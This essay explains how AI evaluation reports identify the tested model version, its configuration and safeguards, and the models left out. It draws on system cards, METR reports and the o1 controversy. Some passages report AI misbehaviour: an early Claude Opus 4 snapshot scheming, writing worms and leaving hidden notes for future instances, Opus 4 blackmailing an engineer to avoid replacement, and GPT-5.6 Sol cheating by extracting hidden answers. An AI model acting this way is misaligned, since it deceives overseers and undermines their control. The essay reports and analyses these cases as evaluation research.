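# Scope statements in AI evaluation reports: naming the system, dating the test and accounting for models left out

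## What a scope statement is and what readers infer from it

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. In the scope statement of an evaluation report, the evaluators say which system they tested, when, in what configuration, and which related systems the results do and do not cover. The statement may be five lines near the top of the report or be spread across a methods section, a footnote and an appendix.

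A scope statement is necessary because evaluators test particular software on particular days, but readers remember a name, such as GPT-5 or Claude, that covers many pieces of software over many months.

### From training run to product

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, called *checkpoints*, and may test several before choosing a release candidate, the one they plan to release. The results usually appear in a *system card* (also called a model card or model report), the developer's public report on a model's testing and safeguards. A developer can publish a card even for a model it has decided not to make generally available, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview.

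Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the usual process. The company tests checkpoints throughout training, then judges the model's risk from the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Some of the versions it tests are helpful-only variants, with refusal training reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model can do when it does not refuse.

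After a model is released, other people's programs reach it through an API, an interface that accepts requests and returns answers, and specify the model by an identifier. A *snapshot* is a fixed version that the provider offers under its own identifier, which usually includes a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. An *alias* is an identifier that the provider can point at a different snapshot without changing the name. An undated identifier can be either. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a fixed snapshot. Anthropic's system cards also use "snapshot" for training checkpoints, which can add to the confusion.

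People use a snapshot inside a *configuration*, meaning the safeguards, routing, reasoning effort, tools, prompts, sampling settings and serving provider that surround the weights and affect results. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1, which is open to the public, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards in Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. Anthropic itself mixed up such labels in its *System Card* (2026) for the preceding pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and two days after publication it corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections.

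GPT-5, by contrast, was one name for several sets of weights. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a router sent each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and a mini version of each took over once users reached their usage limits. Mini is a *tier*, a model's place in its family by size, price or capability. A *related model* is any model or mode close enough to the tested one that readers may apply the results to it, such as another tier, a higher-compute mode, a fine-tune or an unreleased version.

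Which of these objects an evaluator can test depends largely on who the evaluator is. Developers can test any checkpoint, while outside evaluators test what the developer gives them access to, often before release. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, tested the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version (judging by its name, one without the usual guardrails). METR published its report on June 26, 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI released the model in its API, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. Academics mostly test after release, using whatever the public API or app serves them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network, an international group of government evaluation bodies, asks all of these evaluators to state the version and settings they tested and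 their relationship with the developer.

### One sentence, four systems

Suppose a report contains the sentence "Model A scored 62% on a hazard test", meaning that it correctly answered 124 of 200 questions about dangerous biology. If the report gives no other information about the system, "Model A" could refer to at least four different systems.

The evaluators may have tested a helpful-only checkpoint from midway through training. In that case, 62% is the score of an unfinished model that didn't refuse, and later training could have raised or lowered it. Or they may have tested the final snapshot through the API, where the model sometimes refuses, so the 76 failures would include both refusals and answers the model didn't know.

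Or they may have typed the questions into the public app, where a separate model called a safety classifier screens requests. If the classifier blocked 60 questions and the scorer counted each block as a failure, the model got 124 of the remaining 140 right, or 89%. Finally, they may have tested Model A mini because it was cheap, and not tested the larger model. A regulator asking what the model itself can answer and a school asking what pupils can get out of the app need different numbers from these tests.

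Five lines would settle the matter:

- **System:** model-a-2026-03-02, standard tier, final release snapshot, called by its dated identifier.
- **Configuration:** developer's API; normal refusal training; no classifiers; high reasoning effort; no tools; default sampling; no system prompt.
- **Test window:** March 9–13, 2026.
- **Results cover:** this snapshot in this configuration.
- **Related models left out:** Model A mini (no budget); Model A Pro (no access); the public app (its classifiers change without notice).

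The system line excludes the half-trained checkpoint and the mini model, and the configuration line excludes the app. The *test window* gives the first and last dates of the reported runs, so someone reading in September can see that the result doesn't cover any change made since March. Readers learn from the last line that nobody tested Model A Pro, so they can't take its absence as a sign that it scored the same or that someone judged it harmless.

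### The chain of inference

A reader who knows what the evaluators tested still has to decide how far the result generalizes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) expresses such inferences as M(F) ∧ A → I. The measured performance M of a set of models F supports an inference I only together with assumptions A, and broader inferences need more assumptions. For Model A, the narrowest claim is "these runs scored 62%", and the next is "this checkpoint scores about 62%". Progressively broader claims cover the released model, the product today, the Model A family, and AI in general.

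Even inferring a checkpoint's performance from its test runs depends on certain conditions. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three that together suffice: the test items are independent of the model (for instance, it did not train on them), they are independent draws from one population of items, and there are enough of them. A score based on 100 items can still be fairly uncertain. In the AAIMES Network's worked example, 83 right answers out of 100 give a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. Failures of the sampling condition can also go unnoticed. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, by imitating the original procedure, the same models did about 11% to 14% worse, though their ranking held. The researchers attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had collected the images.

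Applying a checkpoint's scores to the released model assumes that any later training and any added safeguards did not change the measured behavior. Anthropic relies on this assumption in the biology section of its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, where it calls an earlier helpful-only checkpoint "representative" of the final model. Red teamers, the experts who probe a model for dangerous uses, generally worked with that checkpoint because refusals were lowering scores. The card is also inconsistent about scope. In its summary of the risk findings, Anthropic states that every evaluation in the section ran on the final version, but two pages later it reports that several scores come from the helpful-only checkpoint. Someone who read only the summary would attribute those scores to the wrong version.

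Today's product matches the released model only if the name still points to the same snapshot and the provider hasn't changed the systems around the model. Often neither condition holds for long. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the alias chat-latest as moving to a new snapshot on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026, so a July score and a December score under that name belong to different models. OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5 Instant on May 28 without renaming it. Fixing the weights doesn't fully prevent changes either. Anthropic warns that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change under a fixed identifier. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images, and it advised customers who use image inputs to rerun their evaluations. Differences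 between versions can be large. In a study cited in the essay *Version Drift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as served in March and June 2023 and found substantial changes in mathematics, code generation and other tasks.

Extending a result to the whole family assumes that its tiers perform alike on the property tested. OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5 show that this assumption can be badly wrong. Without web access, the reasoning model correctly answered 55% of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, while the fast model answered 46%, the mini reasoning model 22% and the nano version 11%. A report could therefore accurately give GPT-5's score as 55% or 22%, depending on which model was tested.

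The broadest inference a reader can draw from a test is about "AI" in general. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of 18,574 research papers, defines the "publication elicitation gap" as the difference between the systems a paper tested and the systems a reasonable reader today would take it to be about. In a hypothetical but typical case, researchers test GPT-4o mini on clinical diagnosis with reasoning, tools and web search all off, and write in the abstract that language models fail at it. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a clinician believes it. Each person behaves reasonably, but the qualifier that would have limited the claim is lost. Gringras and Salahshoor add that they do not know whether a stronger model would have passed.

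If one model in one configuration really does a task, that is enough to show that some AI system can do it. A failure supports the claim that AI cannot do the task only if the tested system was about as good as any available and the testers brought out its full ability. Omitting a model therefore matters most when a failure is reassuring, because the omitted model might have succeeded.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that two inferences can each be warranted without the two in sequence being warranted. In Reynolds's example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the texts, and lawyers separately catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a research application. Both findings are true, but neither study looked for omissions. If the application silently omits a controlling case on 20% of requests, a fifth of the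 final memos are still defective. Reynolds recommends recording five fields for every study and comparing them whenever two studies are combined: the object, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Matching fields are necessary but not sufficient. For example, reviewers might catch a weak system's crude errors and miss a strong system's subtle ones, so their average success rate would not be accurate for either system. A shared product name also does not show that two studies had the same object.

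### Scope and validity

Scope is what a result is about, and a scope statement consists mostly of three of Reynolds's fields: the object, the conditions and the period. The population of cases and the outcome belong mainly to the test itself and raise the separate question of validity, which is whether the test measures what its makers claim it measures. The AAIMES Network divides validity into construct validity, which is whether the metric captures the property it is supposed to capture, and external validity, which is whether the testing conditions reflect the use that the evaluation addresses.

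External validity overlaps with scope, since nobody can judge whether the test conditions match a real use without knowing what they were. Freiesleben and Zezulka go further and treat validity as a property of how a score is interpreted rather than of the test, so applying a sound result to an untested model is itself a validity failure. Still, faults in validity and faults in scope need different repairs. Gringras and Salahshoor use HumanEval, a programming benchmark, to separate the question of whether a benchmark measures coding ability well, which Bean and colleagues took up in a review of 445 benchmarks, from the question of whether an old model's score shows what AI can do now. Even a perfect benchmark would not solve the second problem.

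A scope statement also cannot fix a bad test, even if it names the exact checkpoint. Anthropic's card includes an automated test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade the screening systems of gene-synthesis companies. The company doubts that a high score is strong evidence that the designs would work biologically, and it plans to drop the test.

METR knew which checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol it was testing, but its estimates of the model's time horizon still differ by a factor of more than twenty. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimates differ because the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and the result depends on how METR counts those attempts. If METR counts them as failures, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence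 interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours, which is beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

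## Identifying the model version that was tested

The line that names the system in a scope statement has to identify one set of weights. Evaluators can use a marketing name, an interface identifier, a dated snapshot, an internal checkpoint label or, when the weights are public, a hash of the files. Outsiders can check more with some of these than with others.

| Kind of name | Example | What an outsider can check |
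|---|---|---|
| Marketing name | Claude Opus 4 | Only that a product of that name exists |
| Interface identifier | claude-opus-4-7 | How the model behind the identifier scores today |
| Dated snapshot | claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | Whether a rerun gives a similar score, until the provider retires the snapshot |
| Internal checkpoint label | o1-near-final-checkpoint | Whether two published results came from the same checkpoint |
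| Hash of open weights | a 64-character string | Whether a downloaded file is the same, byte for byte, as the tested one |

An interface identifier is more exact than a marketing name because it is the string the evaluators' program sent. But an undated identifier, such as the claude-opus-4-7 given in longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, may be an alias. Evaluators can check this in the provider's documentation on the day of the test and note the answer in the report.

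A dated snapshot identifier is usually the best name for a closed model that is already on sale. Anyone with an account can send the same questions to the same snapshot and compare scores, though they have to trust that the provider has not changed the weights behind the identifier.

Evaluators who test a model before release often have no public identifier to cite, because the checkpoint they used may never go on sale. They have only the developer's label or one they made up, but even that can help readers match results. In its November summary of a test of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) noted that the same snapshot appears as "Model 3 Early" in its separate assessment of AI research at Anthropic. Without that note, someone who read both reports could have mistaken one model for two. The label also suggests that a later version of Model 3 exists, although METR states its main conclusions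 about "Claude Mythos 5.2".

Evaluators can identify an open-weights model exactly by reporting a hash of its weights file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single byte of the file produces a different string. Anyone who downloads the weights can recompute the hash, and a match shows that the files are identical. A mismatch is harder to interpret, since it could mean that somebody retrained the model, compressed its weights to lower precision, or saved the same numbers in another file format. A developer could also publish a hash of closed weights. The public couldn't recompute it, but an auditor with access could later confirm that the developer released the file it had tested.

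### The o1 system card

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 on December 5, 2024, with a system card. On several tests in the card, o1 did worse than its predecessor, o1-preview. The industry analyst Dylan Patel concluded that o1 was worse than o1-preview in many ways. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon replied that OpenAI had not run some of the benchmarks on the version it released.

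OpenAI posted the card as a paper later that month, and the paper has a short section on the scope of testing that names two model versions, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release. OpenAI had run its standard safety tests on the release, covering disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucination and bias, as well as its chain-of-thought checks and multilingual tests. External red teamers had worked with the near-final checkpoint, as had the staff who ran the evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks. Between the two versions, OpenAI had made the model better at following instructions and producing requested formats. It described these changes as incremental improvements to an unchanged base model and judged that the earlier results still applied.

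Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, objected that OpenAI had tested a substantially worse model than o1 and published the results under o1's name. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, realized this only after drafting a review of the card, which he then had to rewrite. On December 11 he asked OpenAI which results came from the released model, and two days later he still had no substantive answer. Although he read the card carefully and had a week to spend on it, he could not sort its results by version, so he guessed. He assumed that the disappointing jailbreak scores came from an earlier checkpoint and that METR, an outside tester, had used the final o1. According to OpenAI's later account, he was wrong about METR, and also wrong about the jailbreak scores unless OpenAI had replaced those figures in the meantime.

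Mowshowitz was most concerned about the Preparedness results, which OpenAI used to rate o1 medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low risk for cybersecurity and autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that its tests gave a lower bound on the risk. Mowshowitz argued that deciding whether a model is safe requires an upper bound, and that testing a weaker checkpoint makes the lower bound even less informative. He thought o1 might deserve a medium rating in more categories, though a high rating would have surprised him. He also complained that o1 pro, a stronger mode launched alongside o1, had no card.

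Roon didn't dispute the facts. Roon wrote that the Preparedness tests had used an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions, and that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way". When asked why OpenAI didn't test the current version and revise the card, Roon answered that progress was so rapid that the company had to write more of these cards. Roon added that the Preparedness tests were meant more to certify that models are not dangerous than to show off what they can do.

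That explains why nobody at OpenAI minded publishing unflattering scores, but it doesn't help the safety case. If the tests are meant to show that a model lacks dangerous abilities, low scores are reassuring, and testing a weaker version makes the released model look safer than it may be. In advertising, the company could at least say that the released version was better than its scores.

How much the change mattered probably depends on the test. Better formatting should make little difference to a short question about virology, but it could make a large difference when a model has to call tools correctly for an hour. METR estimated that around 70% of the failures it observed in o1 were likely spurious, including failures to use the tools it had provided. If a model failed 60 of 100 tasks, 42 of the failures would be spurious at that rate, and a version that avoided half of them could solve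 up to 61 tasks instead of 40. This could happen even if the base model had not changed, as OpenAI argued, because spurious failures come from how the model applies its abilities. METR also lacked information about the tool formats OpenAI had used in training, so a better checkpoint would not have removed all of these failures.

Differences between the tested and released versions confused readers of o3's scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and of Llama 4 Maverick's place on a chatbot leaderboard. STREAM, a reporting standard for dangerous-capability evaluations, includes a criterion on stating the model version.

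### How later reports identify versions

xAI dealt with the matter in one sentence. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), all the evaluations come from "a near-final release checkpoint". Readers don't have to sort the results as o1's readers did, but xAI gives the checkpoint no label or date and doesn't describe what it changed before release. Small changes could matter to some of its conclusions. For instance, xAI judged that Grok 4 Fast had weaker dual-use capabilities than the larger Grok 4, meaning abilities that serve both harmless and harmful ends. One of the results behind this was a 30% success rate on CyBench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. That is equivalent to 12 challenges, so a final version that solved two more would have scored 35%.

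xAI apparently ran its final rounds of safety evaluations for Grok 4 on the version it released, according to a 2025 index of AI companies' safety practices from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The institute noted the same for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Llama 4. Google and Meta may still have tested the released versions of those two models and not mentioned it.

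For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic tested several snapshots with the normal safety training, several helpful-only snapshots, and the final release candidate. It states in the system card's introduction that every evaluation refers to the final, publicly available snapshot unless otherwise specified. Two pages later, it adds that many of the dangerous-capability evaluations report the highest score from any snapshot, because some snapshots did better on biological and chemical weapons and others on hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic included the scores from all the snapshots in its assessment.

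Reporting the highest score from any snapshot on each test is sensible for deciding on safeguards, where underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it, but it is a poor way to describe a product. The best biology score and the best hacking score may come from different snapshots, so the combined profile may not belong to any model that ever existed. Choosing the highest score also favors lucky runs. Suppose three snapshots each have a true accuracy of 60%. On a test of 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, and if the errors are independent, the best of the three scores will average about 64%.

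Anthropic also pooled versions in a check for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic as saying that it drew 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests from two partly trained snapshots, as well as the final snapshot and a helpful-only one, and had another model grade them for refusals and deliberate inaccuracy. This is a reasonable check on the whole set of evaluations, but it gives a rate for the released model only if the results are broken down by snapshot.

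In its September 1, 2026, card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic uses the final snapshot by default and promises to state in each section which of the two configurations it tested. It uses Mythos 5.1 to measure the model's underlying capabilities and Fable 5.1 to measure what the general public gets. Outside evaluators may receive a version with harmlessness training, one without it, or both. Three weeks later, in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported how well a helpful-only variant could run a simulated covert influence campaign and how the ordinary model behaved as an agent without the extra safeguards it has in production. Attributing both results to "Claude Opus 5.5" would treat two versions as one, and customers normally use neither in the form tested.

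OpenAI's outside testers worked on the near-final checkpoint of o1. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the final checkpoint and the model's raw chain of thought, so METR could read the reasoning behind an answer.

Evaluators comparing two models need to identify the version of each. In METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 (2026), the new model generally outperformed Claude Mythos Preview on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR specifies that it tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Some of the improvement may therefore have happened during the rest of Mythos Preview's own training, so the gap between the two finished models could be smaller than METR's comparison suggests.

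### Apollo Research and the early Claude Opus 4

A model's behavior can change more than its abilities do between an early checkpoint and release. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes early snapshots as often incoherent. Some took on personas with undesirable goals, and early candidate models would readily take actions such as planning terrorist attacks when prompted to.

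Anthropic gave an early snapshot of Opus 4 to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, to check for sabotage and scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the developers do not share). Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. When asked follow-up questions after scheming, the snapshot sometimes doubled down on the deception. In some runs it tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents or left hidden notes for future instances of itself, all to undermine its developers' intentions.

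Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed, and it didn't think the snapshot could cause catastrophic harm by scheming. The snapshot was also worse than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI models. But its rates of deception were high enough that Apollo advised Anthropic against deploying the model "either internally or externally".

Anthropic had seen much the same behavior in its own tests. It attributed most but not all of it to a fault it had not yet fixed in that snapshot: the model followed harmful instructions far too readily when they appeared in the system prompt, the text in which a developer sets up the model's task. Most of Apollo's scenarios used a system prompt with an instruction to pursue some goal at any cost, and none used an ordinary prompt for a helpful and honest assistant. Anthropic then changed the training over several rounds and restored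 a relevant dataset it had accidentally left out. It judged that this had largely solved the problem and that the final model was about as cautious as earlier ones.

Anthropic did not have Apollo's tests rerun on the final model. It believes the released Opus 4 would behave roughly like other deployed models in such scenarios, based partly on similar scenarios in its own automated audit. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called the choice not to hire Apollo again strange, but considered companies that admit no risks at all far worse.

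The commenter has a point, and a second round of testing after the fix could have done more than confirm that it worked. It would have given testers a better chance of finding any subtler cause of deception, which is hard to detect when a model fails many of Apollo's scenarios simply because it obeys almost any system prompt. Anthropic's audit is still evidence about the final model, but readers cannot compare its results directly with Apollo's.

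News outlets differed in how clearly they reported that Apollo had tested an early version of Claude Opus 4. TechCrunch's *A safety institute advised against releasing an early version of Anthropic's Claude* (Wiggers, 2025) used "early" in the headline and opening sentence. Its next paragraph said that Apollo had tested how "Opus 4" might behave. Quartz also wrote that Apollo had assessed an early snapshot. The aggregator site Best of AI (2025) published a summary of the TechCrunch article under the same title. The summary said that Apollo tested Claude Opus 4 and "advised against its early deployment". In that phrase, "early" describes the deployment instead of the model, which suggests that Apollo wanted Anthropic to delay releasing the finished model. The summary mentions the version only after listing the findings.

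The mistake is easy to make because the snapshot had no name of its own. The phrase "the early Claude Opus 4 snapshot" is in square brackets each time it appears in the card's quotation from Apollo, so it replaced Apollo's original wording. People who shorten such a phrase keep the product name because readers recognize it. A separate label, such as "Opus 4 checkpoint A", would have been harder to shorten misleadingly.

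The card also reports that Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs of a fictional scenario that left it no other way to avoid replacement, even when the replacement supposedly shared its values. By Anthropic's stated default, this result describes the final model. Quartz covered both results in one article. Without the word "early", readers would have no reason to think that the blackmail result applied to the product they could use and the other to a version Anthropic had since retrained.

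### Testing early and testing late

Evaluators have reason to test versions before the final one, even though the final one is what people will use. Apollo's result was useful partly because it came early. Anthropic still had time to retrain the model, which is slow, and could check its own diagnosis against an outsider's. If Apollo had first seen the model a few days before launch, Anthropic would have had to choose between postponing the release and ignoring the advice.

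Late testing also limits what evaluators can do. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), which it calls preliminary, METR had API access for 10 business days and used five tasks. It also had 10 business days for its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), in which it ran only a few tests and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. An outside evaluator in that position depends on the developer to identify which version produced each score. METR's observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 are limited for a different reason, because they concern the snapshot that METR calls "Early" elsewhere and date from September 23, 47 days before it published them.

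Developers are also short of time. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic describes using the model, under time pressure, to debug the software that was evaluating it. Anthropic considered the risk small in this case but warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they do not fully understand. Requiring every test to wait for the final snapshot would add more work to the last days before release.

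A reasonable compromise is to run the long tests on an early checkpoint and repeat a sample of them on the release. Anthropic does something more thorough internally, and for the Claude 4 models it generally repeated all its evaluations on each snapshot. Outside evaluators rarely have the access or the time for that. If the evaluators of Model A had needed to run their 200-question hazard test before release, they could have written:

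- **System tested:** internal checkpoint model-a-rc1, saved February 9, 2026.
- **Released version:** model-a-2026-03-02.
- **Changes in between (according to the developer):** two weeks of training on following instructions.
- **Rerun on the released version:** 50 of the 200 questions, chosen at random. The checkpoint had answered 30 of these correctly, and the release answered 31.

Rerunning only 50 questions saves effort but gives an imprecise result. At a score near 62%, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way, compared with about 7 points for the full 200. Asking both versions the same questions helps, because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so much of the chance variation cancels out. The evaluators could be fairly sure that the last two weeks of training had not changed the model's score drastically, but they could not rule out a change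 of five points.

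## Stating the safeguards, settings and serving provider

Each part of a model's configuration can change its score, so two evaluators can test the same weights on the same questions and get very different results. Evaluators therefore need to describe the whole configuration.

### One set of weights under two names

In its September 2026 card, Anthropic divides the results between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, its two names for the same weights, roughly like this:

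| Subject of the tests | Name | Setup |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and autonomy risks | Mythos 5.1 | Some scores come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot |
| Hacking ability | Mythos 5.1 | API, safeguards off |
| Strength of the hacking safeguards | Fable 5.1 | Classifiers on |
| Harmful requests, malicious use of agents | Either | No production classifiers |
| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in material an agent reads) | Fable 5.1 | Classifiers on; older models answer some blocked requests |
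| Alignment, honesty, welfare | Mostly Mythos 5.1 | One extra audit covers both names with classifiers on |
| General capabilities | Mixed | Varies by benchmark |

The name a report gives the system matters most for hacking tests. Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials (98%) on a test built from flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic reports no hacking scores for Fable 5.1 because its classifiers fired consistently on these tests, and most interfaces then pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 is nearly identical to Opus 4.8 on such tasks. The 98% success rate therefore applies to the weights but not to the product that the public can use.

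The names are less reliable elsewhere in the card. In the tests of harmful requests, Anthropic uses "Fable 5.1" and "Mythos 5.1" interchangeably except where it distinguishes them by system prompt, rather than by classifiers. The model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests through the API with no system prompt, and to 99.53% on claude.ai with a near-final version of the product's prompt. Anthropic lists both figures under Fable 5.1. In its table on elections, however, it lists a claude.ai score obtained with Fable 5.1 under Mythos 5.1.

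"Mythos 5.1" also has more than one meaning. Anthropic describes it in one place as having no safeguards, which fits the hacking tests. Elsewhere, Anthropic describes it as having more permissive safeguards, which fits the extra audit, where it ran with every classifier except those for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's summary of general capabilities lists Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 in one column and gives them separate scores in only one row. On that row's test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical command-line tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic doesn't explain the gap, but blocked requests are the most likely cause, since the safeguards are the only stated difference between the two. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the gap is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than five points.

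Safeguards can lower a safety score as well as a capability score. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reasoned that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because the underlying model was the same. That was a fair guess, and the audit of the 5.1 pair gives it some support. But with classifiers and fallback switched on, Fable 5.1 did slightly worse on several measures because the models that took over some conversations were less well aligned.

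### How to score a blocked request

When a classifier blocks a request, evaluators can leave the task out, count it as a failure, or grade the replacement model's answer. Suppose a classifier blocks 20 of 100 tasks, the tested model solves 72 of the other 80, and the replacement solves 10 of the 20. Leaving out the blocked tasks gives a score of 90%. This is the closest of the three to the tested model's ability without the classifier, although the blocked tasks are not a random sample and may have been harder. Counting them as failures gives 72%, which reflects the experience of a customer who gets only refusals. Grading the replacement's answers gives 82%, which reflects the experience of a customer whose blocked requests go to the replacement.

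In June 2026, outside testers of Fable 5 had to choose whether to let another model answer flagged prompts. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, Anthropic's own apps sent these prompts to Opus 4.8 automatically, but the API returned a refusal unless the evaluator had enabled the fallback. The testing company Vals AI published scores both ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback and ranked second. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th.

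The two figures also show roughly how the model itself did. The fallback added 37.6 points, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions, and at most the 44.4% it didn't get right unaided. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer was therefore between 89% and 100%. It looks like a strong science model that was often prevented from answering. An average over many subjects would have hidden this almost entirely. On Vals AI's overall index, the change in scoring moved Fable 5 only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

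Evaluators may not notice a substitution unless they look for it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event, not in the answer. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, used the logs to separate tasks with a switch from those without. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on tasks with a switch to Opus 4.8.

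One of Fable 5's safeguards was even harder to report because Anthropic did not at first show users when it was active. It restricted help with developing frontier language models. After criticism, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible, and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". Anyone who tested Fable 5 on AI engineering in its first days could have recorded a low score without knowing that the safeguard had contributed to it.

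Even a few safeguard interventions can make a comparison uncertain. On Toolathlon, a test of office and data tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 77.8% with its classifiers on, and Claude Opus 5 scored 80.6% with its classifiers off. The classifiers ended four of Fable 5.1's 324 trials, and a fallback model did some or all of the work in 11 more. If the four had succeeded, Fable 5.1 would have scored 79.0%, still below Opus 5. The other 11 may also have lowered its score, but Anthropic does not report how many of those the fallback model failed.

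### The debugging score that fell by 60 points

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after launch, because of new US export controls. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases and restored access on July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, warned that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and that flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8.

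Soon afterward, Fable 5's debugging score on the BridgeBench benchmark reportedly fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Saxton (2026), in *Judge the whole stack, not the model card*, takes these figures from a July 3 Decrypt article by Jose Antonio Lanz. The classifier had diverted nine of the 12 tasks to another model, and the benchmark had scored each of those nine as zero.

Three perfect results and nine zeros would average 25.0 out of 100, not 25.9, so BridgeBench must weight its tasks unequally or calculate the score in some other way. Still, 25.9 is close to the highest score possible for a model that received only three of the 12 tasks. Fable 5 seems to have done very well on those three, but three tasks are too few to show that its debugging ability was unchanged.

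Scoring the diverted tasks as zero makes some sense, because it matches what a customer gets through the API with the fallback turned off. But people using Anthropic's apps get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead, and the zeros are not evidence that the weights got worse. Anthropic's post predates the test and doesn't mention BridgeBench, but the company had predicted this kind of problem.

Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* also compared scores before and after, and found a smaller loss. Fable 5 scored 54.8% on Mercor's software engineering benchmark, APEX-SWE, after its return, about 10 points lower than in June. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that involved diagnosing faults from system logs and similar data, where its score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. Its score fell by only two points on tasks that involved connecting software systems, and hardly changed on a separate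 benchmark of professional work (43.6% before, 43.3% after). This pattern is roughly what one would expect if a classifier misclassified debugging as hacking.

Mercor doesn't state how it scored diverted tasks. If it graded Opus 4.8's answers, that would help explain why its drop was much smaller than BridgeBench's, because Opus 4.8 alone scores 45.3% on APEX-SWE. Readers need to know the scoring rule to compare the two drops.

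### Effort, tools and sampling

Many models have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much they work through a problem before and while answering. Providers also sell higher-compute modes under names such as "Pro". More effort usually improves results. On CursorBench, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 68.0% at medium effort and 73.4% at maximum effort.

FrontierCode, a set of 150 programming tasks, is an exception. Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort, with 63.6%. At higher settings its code kept getting more correct, but it sometimes made small unrequested changes, such as adding a comment in a neighboring file, and the benchmark fails any solution that strays outside the task. Anthropic compares the 63.6% with 64.9% for Fable 5 at "xhigh", the second-highest setting. Without the setting names, readers couldn't tell that this compares each model at a favorable setting. Developers can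 also report the wrong setting. Anthropic first reported that Fable 5 had done best on Vending-Bench at maximum effort, and corrected this to high effort two days later.

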